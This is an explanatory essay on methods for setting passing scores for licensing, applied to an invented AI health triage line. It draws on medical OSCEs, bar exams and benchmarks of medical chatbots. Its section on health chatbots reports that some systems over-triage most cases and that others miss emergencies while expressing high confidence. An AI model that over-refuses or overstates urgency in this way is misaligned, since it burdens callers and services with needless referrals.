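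Human judges shouldn't see the AI's answers before they finish. The judges in the experiment by Clauser, Mee and colleagues followed the data they were given even when the data were false. A panel that learned the AI had got only seven of 15 questions right might start to think the questions were hard.

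## Setting a passing score from observed performances and adopting it

The health line's test calls with actors need a separate passing score. A call can go right or wrong in so many ways that judges would struggle to make the estimates the Angoff method requires, which are a borderline nurse's chances of getting each point right. It is easier to watch a range of people do the work, decide who was good enough, and see what those people scored.

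Examiners in medicine do this in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of stations, most of which have an actor playing a patient. The examiner fills in a checklist, which produces the station score, and separately gives an overall rating of the performance. The organisers then use the ratings to set the passing score.

### Ten nurses and one head injury

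In an invented example, ten nurses each take a call from an actor playing the man on blood thinners who has bumped his head. An examiner scores each call out of 100, rates it from 1 to 4, and says whether the nurse should pass.

| Overall rating | Station scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fail) | 45, 55 | 50 |
| 2 (borderline) | 60, 67, 71 | 66 |
| 3 (good) | 70, 74, 78, 82 | 76 |
| 4 (excellent) | 86 | 86 |

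The contrasting groups method compares the scores of people who should pass with the scores of people who should fail. Here the examiner fails the nurses who scored 45, 55, 60 and 71. The nurse who scored 71 was thorough and courteous but never asked about medicines. With many candidates, the organisers would plot the distribution of scores for each group and set the passing score where the two curves cross. With only ten, they can take the midpoint between the highest failing score, 71, and the lowest passing score, 67, which is 69.

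The borderline group method uses only the three nurses with a rating of 2. Their average score, 66, becomes the passing score. Some examiners use the median instead, which would be 67.

Borderline regression uses all ten nurses. The organisers fit a straight line that predicts the score from the rating, choosing the line that makes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible in total. For these nurses it is:

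station score = 40 + 12 × overall rating

A borderline rating is 2, so the passing score is 40 + 24 = 64. Each station has its own line, and the passing score for the whole examination is the sum of the stations' passing scores.

The advantage of regression is clearest when few candidates are borderline. *Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) analysed an OSCE taken by 107 Korean medical students. At a station where examiners rated 63 students borderline, the two borderline methods gave almost the same passing score, 51.1 and 50.9. At a station with only 17 borderline students, the borderline group method gave 54.7 and failed 29 students, while regression gave 57.5 and failed 36.

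Regression also has weaknesses. At that second station, the examiners' ratings accounted for only 28% of the variation in scores, so the line predicted a borderline student's score poorly. The passing score also depends on which number stands for "borderline". *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* uses the midpoint of its rating scale, which is 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 6. Using the midpoint of the nurses' scale, 2.5, would raise their passing score from 64 to 70 without changing any nurse's rating.

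### One test, several passing scores

In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) used four methods to set a passing score for a test in which physiotherapy students help an actor move in bed. They then calculated how many of 92 earlier students would have failed under each method.

| Method | Passing score | Students who would fail |
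|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 1 |
| Patient safety | 85.0% on safety items, 66.1% on the rest | 3 |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 26 |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 36 |

In the patient safety method, nine judges picked the checklist items essential to safety. They all agreed on 14 of the 48 items and set a separate passing score for those.

The gap between one failure and 36 probably arose because the Angoff judges saw no student results and expected much lower scores than the earlier students achieved. Those students averaged 88.1% on the checklist, so even a student who looked borderline to an examiner could score in the eighties.

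Tappan and colleagues also found that the examiners' pass or fail decisions depended heavily on the safety items, while the total score had no statistically significant effect. This undermines the two strictest passing scores. The examiners were judging safety, but the methods behind these scores converted their judgements into a higher required total, which a student could reach partly through good communication and documentation. Tappan and colleagues preferred the patient safety method for this reason and because few students would fail under it. The second reason is weaker, since a low failure rate doesn't show that the students who passed were safe.

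Different judges set some of those scores, which could explain part of the gap. In Park, Ahn and colleagues' *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* (2018), the same six professors used every method on the same 250 questions. The Angoff method gave a passing score of 71.3% and the Bookmark method 64.5%. The Ebel method, in which judges sort questions by relevance and difficulty before making their estimates, gave 62.2%.

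No method is always the strictest. The Angoff method gave the lowest passing score for the physiotherapy students and the highest for the radiological technologists. In *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, the Angoff standard agreed with the borderline methods for senior doctors in training but was significantly lower for junior ones.

Changing the method sometimes affects a passing score more than changing the judges. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* compared a panel of teachers with a panel of language models. The teachers' passing score was 64.67% and the models' was 64.48%, and the same 21 of 73 students failed under both. The Cohen method, which bases the passing score on how the best students did, gave 68.20%, and 26 students failed.

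A board should therefore choose its method, like its comparison group, before it sees any results, and for a reason connected with the test. Otherwise, with a spread like the one in the physiotherapy study, an AI's developer could push for a method that sets the passing score as much as 18 percentage points lower.

### Rating AI transcripts

These methods are easy to apply to AI conversations, because testers already score many of them with a rubric similar to an examiner's checklist. A prominent example is HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides whether the AI's response meets each one. The response's score is the points it earns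 divided by the maximum possible, and the overall score is the average across conversations.

OpenAI also published scores for responses that physicians wrote, and Microsoft's benchmark of difficult diagnoses includes physicians' scores. Neither benchmark has a passing score. Physicians' average scores provide a human baseline but don't show which of their responses were good enough. To derive a passing score, someone would have to rate each physician's response as a whole and compare the ratings with the rubric scores.

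For every test call a nurse takes, the triage service needs a rubric score and an overall rating from a judge who hasn't seen that score. It also needs many nurses. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* warns that borderline regression relies on a large number of candidates. Sixty nurses would be a sensible start, since about that many candidates take a typical sitting of the British test for overseas doctors.

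Some of these nurses need to perform badly, because a regression based only on good calls can estimate a borderline call's score only by extrapolation. The health line trusts all its own nurses, so their calls may include few failures. Trainees and newly licensed nurses without telephone experience can supply the weaker performances. Their calls would help locate the passing score, but the human baseline should still come from the line's own nurses.

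The judges should read transcripts from the nurses and the AI in random order, without knowing who took each call. Otherwise a judge's distrust of AI or admiration for its fluency may affect the marks. Transcripts remove the voice but still show a nurse's interruptions, hesitations and restarted sentences. An editor can delete the hesitations but mustn't reword the advice. The organisers should also ask the judges to guess who took each call. If half the transcripts come from the AI and the judges guess correctly 90% of the time, they aren't really blind.

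The organisers should calculate the passing score from the nurses' calls alone, using a formula they fix before the test. The AI's performance then can't affect the passing score, even if the judges rate all the calls in one batch. The ratings of the AI's calls are still useful for checking the rubric. If AI calls that score about 64 get worse overall ratings than nurses' calls with the same score, the rubric is missing something that matters to the judges.

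The service has to meet its standard separately on plain and hidden emergencies, so each kind needs its own regression. The service still needs the list of critical errors, because penalty points alone may not be enough to fail a dangerous response. Suppose a rubric has 30 points for good questions and clear advice, and a penalty of 10 for telling someone with a head injury to wait until morning. A response that earns all 30 points but gives that advice scores 20 ÷ 30, or 67%, which is above a passing score of 64%.

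### From recommendation to vote

A panel only recommends a passing score. The body responsible for the licence decides whether to adopt it, and usually wants to know first how many people would fail.

The Hofstee method, like the Beuk compromise, calculates a passing score from judgements about both the score and the failure rate. Each judge states the lowest and highest passing scores they would accept, and the lowest and highest failure rates. For example, the triage judges' average answers might be 60 and 72 for the score, and 5% and 20% for the share of the health line's own nurses who would fail.

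On a graph with passing scores along the bottom and failure rates up the side, the organisers draw a straight line from a score of 60 and a failure rate of 20% to a score of 72 and a failure rate of 5%. Each extra point on the passing score lowers the tolerated failure rate by 1.25 percentage points. The organisers then plot the percentage of nurses who would actually fail at each score. If 10 of 80 nurses scored below 66, the actual failure rate at 66 is 12.5%. The straight line is also at 12.5% there (20 − 6 × 1.25 = 12.5), so the two lines cross and the Hofstee passing score is 66.

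The result depends partly on who takes the test, so boards often use the method only as a check. The Medical Council of Canada's *Technical report on the 2020 standard-setting exercise for the NAC Examination* (2022) explains in unusual detail how this works. The examination is an OSCE for doctors who trained abroad and want to enter a Canadian residency.

The council chose 20 physicians from about 250 interested physicians and split them into two panels, matched for region, specialty, experience and other characteristics. For each of ten stations, the physicians rated the score sheets of 75 candidates as a fail, a pass or a pass with superior performance. For each physician and station, the council took the midpoint between the highest score the physician failed and the lowest score the physician passed. It then combined these midpoints across stations and physicians, mostly by taking medians.

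The first round gave passing scores of 48.7% and 43.8% for the two panels, or 46.3% combined. The physicians then saw that 7.4% of first-time candidates would fail, discussed the results and rated everything again. The combined passing score rose to 50.2%, and the failure rate rose to 13.0%.

In the Hofstee check, the physicians said they would accept a passing score between 49.6% and 66.7% and a failure rate between 18.0% and 38.5%. The council concluded that the passing score of 50.2% was consistent with the physicians' views because it was inside the first range. But the failure rate of 13.0% was below their minimum. The Hofstee method would have produced a higher passing score. The examination committee approved the recommendation unanimously in November 2020.

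The score sheets also made it easier for the physicians to agree, because they read the sheets in order from lowest score to highest and mainly had to choose a cutoff. Judges of AI transcripts should see the calls in random order and without scores, even though their ratings will look less consistent.

A passing score can affect the supply of practitioners. In 2014, MDDUS's *Raise pass marks for overseas graduates* reported on research for the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in Britain. The researchers found that the GMC's test for overseas doctors was too easy compared with the standard of British graduates, but acknowledged that raising the passing score would affect workforce planning. A board may weigh the harm from a shortage of doctors, but it should record this as a separate reason instead of presenting the lower score as a finding about competence.

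### The bar examination

American states share a bar examination but set different passing scores, which ran from 260 to 270 out of 400 on the old Uniform Bar Exam. In July 2026, the first states switched to the NextGen bar exam, which puts more weight on practical skills and has a scale of 500 to 750.

To recommend a passing score, NCBE brought together 84 judges, lawyers and legal educators. They spent a full day defining the minimally qualified candidate, because people tend to start by picturing an ideal lawyer. They decided that this candidate can handle routine and uncontested matters with minimal supervision but needs help with complex writing and sensitive conversations with clients. NCBE then compared results from people who had taken both the old exam and a prototype of the new one, and estimated the pass rate at different scores. Its trustees approved a recommended range of 610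 to 620.

NCBE also published a table that matches each old passing score to a new one, from 260, which becomes 610, to 270, which becomes 620. Because the new range corresponds exactly to the old one, states that disagreed about minimum competence could continue to disagree by the same amount, and NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* shows that they have.

| Passing score | Jurisdictions |
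|---|---|
| 610 | Iowa, Missouri, New Mexico, North Dakota, Washington |
| 612 | Guam, Palau |
| 614 | Indiana |
| 615 | Northern Mariana Islands; Oregon for July 2026 only |
| 616 | Connecticut, District of Columbia, Idaho, Kentucky, Maryland, Virgin Islands |
| 620 | Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Vermont |

A score of 615 passes in Indiana but fails in neighbouring Kentucky, Ohio and Illinois. A 615 was also enough in Oregon in July 2026, but later exams there require 620. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction*, Minnesota had not yet chosen a passing score but planned to accept July results that met the one it eventually set.

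The differences between states' passing scores are defensible to the extent that each state is entitled to decide how much risk its public should bear. They are harder to defend as measurements of minimum competence, because a client in Ohio doesn't need a better lawyer than a client in Indiana. If states license AI systems the same way, a developer can apply first in the state with the lowest passing score.

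A state can also apply a lower passing score to people who have already failed. Washington lowered its passing score on the old exam by six points to match its NextGen score, and FindLaw reports that the change applies to people who took the exam from 2020 onwards. Some of them can therefore pass without having shown any more knowledge of the law than when they failed.

Then Washington's first NextGen exam failed for technical reasons, and the state cancelled it. *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (Hill, 2026) reports that 171 candidates took a replacement exam in September and that the state offered the others admission without an exam. The state could rely on other evidence about those candidates, such as their legal education, but a board wouldn't have such evidence for an AI.

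California has its own bar exam, and the state's Supreme Court sets the passing score. In 2020, the court lowered it from 1,440 to 1,390 out of 2,000, after years of argument over whether California was stricter than it needed to be. In 2025, the court approved a passing score of 534 raw points, below the 560 that the State Bar's testing expert had recommended, because the February exam was faulty. That sitting went so badly that candidates sued the company that supervised it, and the case was settled, according to Law360's *Deal Reached In California Bar Exam Class Action*.

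Lowering the score for everyone made up for the disruption on average, but it gave the same help to a candidate who didn't know the law as to one whose software had crashed. The lower passing score probably helps explain why lawyers already licensed elsewhere did so much better in California that February than a year later.

### What makes an adopted score defensible

Testing specialists judge a passing score mainly by the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, whose current edition was published by three American professional associations in 2014. Tappan and colleagues quote the *Standards*' definition of validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores" for a proposed use. For the triage service, the interpretation is that a system with a passing score can safely take calls alone, so a board has to defend that claim as well as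 the calculation of the score.

Under the Standards, a board should document how it set the score and why. The judges must be qualified, and the procedure must let them use what they know. The score should depend on the knowledge and skill the work requires, and a licensing board shouldn't adjust it to control how many people pass. A board may still use failure rates to check its judges.

American courts have asked similar questions. In *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975), Black candidates who had failed Georgia's bar exam challenged it, and a federal appeals court upheld the passing score of 70. The court accepted that the number, though meaningless by itself, represented the examiners' considered judgement of minimal competence. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), another appeals court rejected a passing score that New York City had set on a police test to produce the number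 of recruits it needed. The court suggested that the city could have justified a score with a professional estimate of the ability the job required. That case concerned employment discrimination, where American law holds tests to a stricter standard than it usually applies to licensing exams.

For the triage service, the practice analysis, role description and hazard list provide the link to the job. The file should also contain the judges' qualifications and any ties to the developer, every rating they gave, the formula, and the results under a second method. It should include the board's decision and reasons, particularly if the board departs from the panel's recommendation. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* adds that research should support the choice of method for the examination's purpose, format and practical limits.

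A rule can look reasonable for years without such support. The GMC's clinical test for overseas doctors used to require a pass in at least 10 of 16 stations, however hard the stations were. Since January 2024, the GMC has set the requirement for each exam by using regression to calculate how many stations a borderline candidate would pass. *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) compared the two rules using the results of 32,234 candidates. The new requirement was nine stations in just over half of the full-length exams, and the overall pass rate was 63.7%, compared with 59.0% under the old rule.

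The change let 1,522 candidates pass who would otherwise have failed. The new rule is easier to justify because it adjusts to the difficulty of the stations, but the comparison can't show whether those doctors are safe without evidence from their later work.

The arithmetic also needs checking. Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, reports a dispute over the Royal College of General Practitioners' exam, in which an examiner gives three marks at each of 12 stations. A group of academics says the college treated these as 36 independent marks, although the three from each station come from the same consultation and the same examiner. They argue that this made the exam look more reliable than it was, and so set the passing score two or three marks too low. The board could easily make the same mistake when scoring an AI on dozens of criteria for a single call, and outsiders can find it only if the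 board publishes its calculations.

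## Weighing unsafe passes against needless failures

A board can do every calculation correctly and still license some unsafe systems and refuse some safe ones. No passing score prevents both mistakes, so someone has to decide how bad each one is. In *Standard Setting 101*, Kane and Kane (2018) treat this as a policy question, asking whether a passing score achieves its purpose without unacceptable drawbacks rather than whether it is accurate.

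An AI that answers a health line makes a similar trade-off in every call. If it sends more callers to emergency care, it misses fewer emergencies but wastes more people's time. Licensing decisions and call decisions need separate ratios. The licensing ratio is how many times worse it is to license an unsafe system than to refuse a safe one. The call ratio is how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a caller to emergency care unnecessarily. A board could reasonably choose a licensing ratio of 9 and a call ratio of 50.

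### How sure a board has to be

Let U be the cost of an unsafe pass and F the cost of a needless failure. Let p be the probability that the candidate is unsafe, given everything the board knows about it. If the board passes the candidate, the expected cost is p × U. If it fails the candidate, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Passing is the better choice when

p × U < (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by U + F gives the rule:

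p < F ÷ (U + F)

If an unsafe pass is 9 times as bad as a needless failure, the board should pass the candidate only if the probability that the candidate is unsafe is below 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. The limit would be 50% if the two errors were equally bad, and 1% if an unsafe pass were 99 times as bad.

The chance that a candidate is unsafe depends on who applies as well as on the score. Suppose a test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If 50 of 100 applicants are unsafe, 45 safe systems and 5 unsafe ones pass, so a system that has passed is 10% likely to be unsafe. If 80 of the 100 are unsafe, 18 safe systems and 8 unsafe ones pass, and that likelihood rises to 31%. A nursing board knows that its candidates have completed nursing school, but nobody knows what share of AI systems would be unsafe at a given job. A board that licenses AI systems therefore needs a more demanding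 test or other evidence to be equally sure.

### What changes when the candidate is an AI

On the invented health line, the nurses miss 200 emergencies a year and a safe AI service would miss 100. Suppose an unsafe one would miss 800, doing no better than a new nurse without telephone experience. If missed emergencies are the only harm counted, passing the unsafe service means 600 more of them a year than keeping the nurses, and failing the safe service means 100 more than passing it. The limit then depends on how long each wrong decision stands.

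| How long the mistakes last | U | F | Highest acceptable chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unsafe service runs for a year, and a refused safe service waits a year | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| The board stops the unsafe service after two months, and a refused safe service waits a year | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The unsafe service runs for a year, and a refused safe service passes a retest after six months | 600 | 50 | 8% |

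Fast detection and central correction of errors can therefore justify passing a system with less certainty, and quick retests can justify a stricter standard. But the middle row applies only if the health line still has enough nurses to take the calls back.

The number of users doesn't change the limit by itself. If twenty health lines want the same service, an unsafe pass does twenty times the harm, but a needless failure also withholds a safe service from twenty times as many callers. If we count only average harm, an AI's reach is as much a reason for haste as for caution, though it is often cited only for caution.

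An AI's reach matters because its errors are correlated. If a board licenses 1,000 nurses who each have a 10% chance of being unsafe, it will usually get between 80 and 120 unsafe nurses. If it licenses one AI with the same 10% chance to do all their work, there is a 10% chance that every call goes to an unsafe system. The expected number of calls handled by an unsafe provider is the same, but supervisors can deal with a hundred unsafe nurses, while a country may have no way to replace all its health lines in a week. A board that considers such a failure worse than the same harm spread out should use a higher U.

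Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. A caller whom one nurse wrongly reassures may ring back and reach another who spots the problem. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health tool the same imaginary emergencies many times, changing the patient's race and sex, remarks from family and friends, and obstacles to getting care. For a worsening asthma attack, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 responses, so asking again would rarely have helped.

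A second AI may help more if it comes from another company. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than models that reviewed their own answers. The advantage averaged only 2.6 percentage points, which suggests that the companies' models share many errors.

### The more accurate system can be the worse one

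Suppose two services each take the same 1,000 calls, of which 50 are emergencies, and make no errors besides the ones below.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Callers sent to emergency care needlessly | 150 | 40 |
| Total errors | 152 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 84.8% | 95.2% |

System B is more accurate than System A and sends 110 fewer callers to emergency care needlessly, but it misses six more emergencies. The two are equally good if one missed emergency is as bad as 110 ÷ 6, or about 18, needless referrals. With a call ratio of 10, where one missed emergency counts as 10 needless referrals, A's errors add up to 10 × 2 + 150 = 170 and B's to 10 × 8 + 40 = 120, so B is better. With a call ratio of 50, the totals are 250 for A and 440 for B, so A is better.

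The triage service's hazard list can't supply this ratio. It rates telling someone with an emergency to stay at home as 5 and a needless trip to emergency care as 2, but the panel chose those numbers to rank the hazards. Dividing them would give a call ratio of 2.5 and make B the winner, which a panel of emergency doctors probably didn't intend.

The ratio also determines how a good service handles a doubtful call. The rule has the same form as the one for licences. With a call ratio of 18, the service should send a caller to emergency care whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (18 + 1), or about 5%. Of the callers at that limit, 18 in 19 will not have needed emergency care, and a score based on accuracy would penalise the service for each of those unneeded referrals.

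However, a fixed ratio can mislead when the numbers are large. On 100,000 calls a year, A would send 15,000 people to emergency care needlessly and B would send 4,000. If most of A's callers went to the same hospital, the queue could delay treatment for someone having a heart attack. So the board should also cap the share of needless referrals, as it would limit needless refusals by an AI that renews prescriptions, like the one in Utah.

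Neither system is good enough for the health line, which requires no more than one missed emergency per 1,000 calls. A board can use the call ratio to compare two systems, but the ratio doesn't lower the standard either must meet.

### Two thresholds in the IDx-DR trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already used separate thresholds for the two kinds of error. It did so for IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and was the first diagnostic AI the FDA authorised to work without a doctor interpreting its results. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision.

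In 2017, staff with four hours' training used the system on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The trial enrolled 900 people, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. Expert photographers took more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing the AI's results. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

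The trial measured the AI's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detected) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it cleared).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The AI had to succeed on both sensitivity and specificity. A system that referred everyone would have had perfect sensitivity but failed on specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a patient safety criterion, because the AI's main purpose is to find people who need an eye specialist. A needless referral does less harm, since the specialist examines the patient before treating anything. The AI missed 25 of 198 people with the disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed that the disease threatened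 their sight.

The trial is strong evidence that the AI's sensitivity exceeds 75%, but weaker evidence that it exceeds the 85% target, because the confidence interval extends below 85%. The designers accepted a 2.5% chance of approving a system whose true sensitivity was only 75%, and up to a 15% chance of failing one whose true sensitivity was 85%, so their limit on unsafe passes was six times as strict. But these percentages are close to the usual conventions for medical trials, and nobody seems to have derived them from the harm each mistake would do.

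The results also exclude 33 people whose photographs the AI rejected as too poor to read, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%. That would be too harsh if the clinic sent them to a specialist anyway, but leaving them out makes the system look more useful than it is. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* reports that sensitivity and specificity both fell when the researchers included patients without a usable photograph. Calls that the triage service hands to a nurse raise the same problem, so the board should decide how to count them before the test.

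### Errors that fail a candidate at once

Separate thresholds still allow a few errors of each kind, whereas other rules fail a candidate for a single critical error. *An empirical evaluation of using domain critical errors in a performance assessment* describes such a rule in a dental licensing examination that several states share. A candidate who removes the decay from a tooth but leaves a cavity slightly the wrong shape for a filling loses a mark, because the next step can correct the shape. But the candidate fails if they drill so deep that the tooth needs a crown instead of a filling.

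The rule accounted for 22 of the 31 failures among the 711 procedures that had both minor and critical errors. In those 22, candidates had made too few minor errors to fail without the critical one, so they would have passed on a total score.

But the examiners often disagreed. Up to three of them inspected each piece of work independently, and an error counted only if at least two recorded it. Examiners recorded 280 critical errors across the whole examination, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 of them, or 40%. If one examiner's record had been enough, many candidates would have failed because of an error that nobody else recorded. At least two judges should therefore independently read any AI transcript that might contain a critical error.

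Automatic failure has another problem when the candidate is an AI, because an AI can take a much longer test than a person. Suppose a service tells one in every 1,000 callers with crushing chest pain to stay at home. In a test with 100 such calls, it has about a 10% chance of making the error and failing. In a test with 1,000 such calls, the chance is 63%, although the service is no less safe. The rule would therefore give the developer a reason to ask for a short test, even though the board needs a long one.

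A better rule for an AI is to set a maximum rate for each critical error, based on how often a careful nurse makes it, and to investigate every instance. Testers can repeat the call many times with small changes in wording. If the error keeps recurring, the service should fail at once, because every caller who describes the problem that way is in danger. If it doesn't, the board can count the error towards the maximum rate.

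### Harm from what an adviser leaves out

NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' medical safety benchmark, suggests that people who list critical errors should worry at least as much about what an AI leaves out as about the dangerous things it might recommend. They tend to think mainly of dangerous recommendations.

The benchmark starts from 100 real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians disguised the patients' identities and chose ten variations of each case that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 test cases. For every case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that failing to recommend the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that recommending it could cause severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the same extreme rating.

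Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical AI tools that look up references before they answer. Depending on the system, following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an essential test. These percentages don't predict how many patients would be hurt, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the AI had only implied it, and a doctor who asked for advice might have thought of the action anyway.

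In the benchmark, recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems did. But a patient whose doctor can't use AI usually still gets the doctor's own plan, so that figure overstates the risk most patients would face if an AI system were refused.

Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians each work through six cases, two with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but many AI systems working alone scored higher still, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions that the AI had made. These scores combine wrong recommendations with missing ones, so a licensing board would also need the physicians' rate of severe errors to compare with the AI systems' rates of 2.9% to 24.6%.

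The combined score weights a mild error at 1, a moderate error at 8 and a severe error at 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to build a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that a patient would accept 24 mild harms to avoid one severe harm. A board could use NOHARM's cases and ratings but would still have to choose its own weights.

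Omissions can also be concentrated in one kind of case. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from missing advice from 0 (none) to 4 (worst). GPT-5.2 scored 0 on five of ten time-critical scenarios but 4 on one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity less dangerous for someone who will do it anyway). An average would hide this, so minimum scores for each hazard have to cover missing advice as well as bad advice.

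### Missed emergencies in tests of health chatbots

Several tests in 2026 reported missed emergencies separately from overall accuracy. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 50 cases, half of them emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and the lungs, 50 of which described emergencies.

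| Test | Emergencies missed | Correct or acceptable answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry, 15 chatbots (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 5.5% on average | 42.0–71.8% |
| Urology, 6 models (Cai and colleagues) | 0–6.7% | 80.7–94.0% |
| Respiratory medicine, 3 chatbots (Xiao and colleagues) | 8–22% | 74.0–88.0% |

The psychiatric chatbots had by far the lowest accuracy but missed a smaller share of emergencies than the respiratory ones. In 763 of their 786 errors, they treated a problem as more urgent than it was. This overcaution is the main objection to them, and accuracy alone doesn't show it. Whether it is acceptable depends on the call ratio. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed, so a rule that handed uncertain cases to a human wouldn't have caught them.

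The urology test is evidence that an AI can catch emergencies without sending everyone to hospital. Cai and colleagues point out that always recommending emergency care would miss no emergencies but get only half the cases right. Four of the six models also missed none, and they wrongly sent at most 4% of the other cases to emergency care. However, a response could recommend the right place for care and still be unsafe. Reviewers found dangerous errors, defined as those that could delay care or encourage unsafe self-treatment, in 28 of the 900 responses.

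Even a rate that counts only mistakes in one direction can understate the risk if it includes easy cases. In the respiratory test, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of all answers but in 8% of emergencies. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 22%. The rate of missed emergencies should therefore be calculated as a share of emergencies, not of all answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. Those responses covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 failures involved the asthma attack. The tool missed none in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as strokes. The result is strong evidence of one serious fault, which a board should treat as a critical error, but 52% is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses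 emergencies in general.

The rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the reference versions of the same emergencies to six other models. The models missed 17% when they had to choose a lettered urgency level, as in the original format, and 50% when they answered a patient's message in their own words. Every miss in the free answers was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no level for that, so graders counted it as "within 24–48 hours". A board that rates a same-day appointment as less dangerous than staying at home, as the triage service's hazard list does, should count the two separately.

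People can do surprisingly poorly on the same kind of task. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same level of urgency as physicians for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3, both now old models. A board that sees only an AI's errors may reject a system that would do better than the current service.

### Who should set the ratios

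Doctors and nurses can estimate how many people die if a service misses their heart attack, and what a needless night in an emergency department does to an elderly patient. But they have no special authority to decide how many such nights are worth one life, which is a question for the public. The board that grants the licence should therefore adopt both ratios, after hearing from people who use the health line, the nurses who work there and the hospitals that would receive the extra patients. As with the hazard ratings, the developer can supply data but shouldn't have a vote.

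Few people could name a call ratio if asked, but choosing between two systems is easier. Someone who prefers system A to system B has a call ratio above 18. The organisers can then replace B with a system that misses four emergencies and still sends 40 callers to hospital needlessly. Compared with this new system, A makes 110 more needless referrals and misses two fewer emergencies, so the two are equally good at a call ratio of 55. Someone who switches from A to the new system has a ratio between 18 and 55, and a few more choices would narrow the range.

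A similar exercise works for the licensing ratio. Participants imagine a group of systems that all look equally safe, but are told that one is unsafe. Someone who would license the whole group if it contained 20 systems, but not if it contained ten, has a licensing ratio between 9 and 19. The organisers should shuffle the choices and repeat a few, since a person who contradicts an earlier answer doesn't yet have a settled view.

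The participants will disagree, but the board doesn't always need to resolve this. If their call ratios range from 30 to 200, A beats B for all of them, but if they range from 10 to 40, the board has to choose a ratio and explain the choice. *Using ROC Analysis to Refine Cut Scores Following a Standard Setting Process* applies the same idea to educational tests. It simulates how different cost ratios and shares of qualified candidates affect the accuracy of pass and fail decisions, so that a board can adjust the score its experts recommended.

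Any scoring method implies a ratio between the two errors, even if nobody states it. Ranking systems by accuracy treats a missed emergency and a needless trip to hospital as equally bad, and B wins. A researcher who needs stable rankings may settle on 24 to 1, and a statistician may use the usual error rates for a clinical trial. People can make any of these choices without considering what the callers would want.

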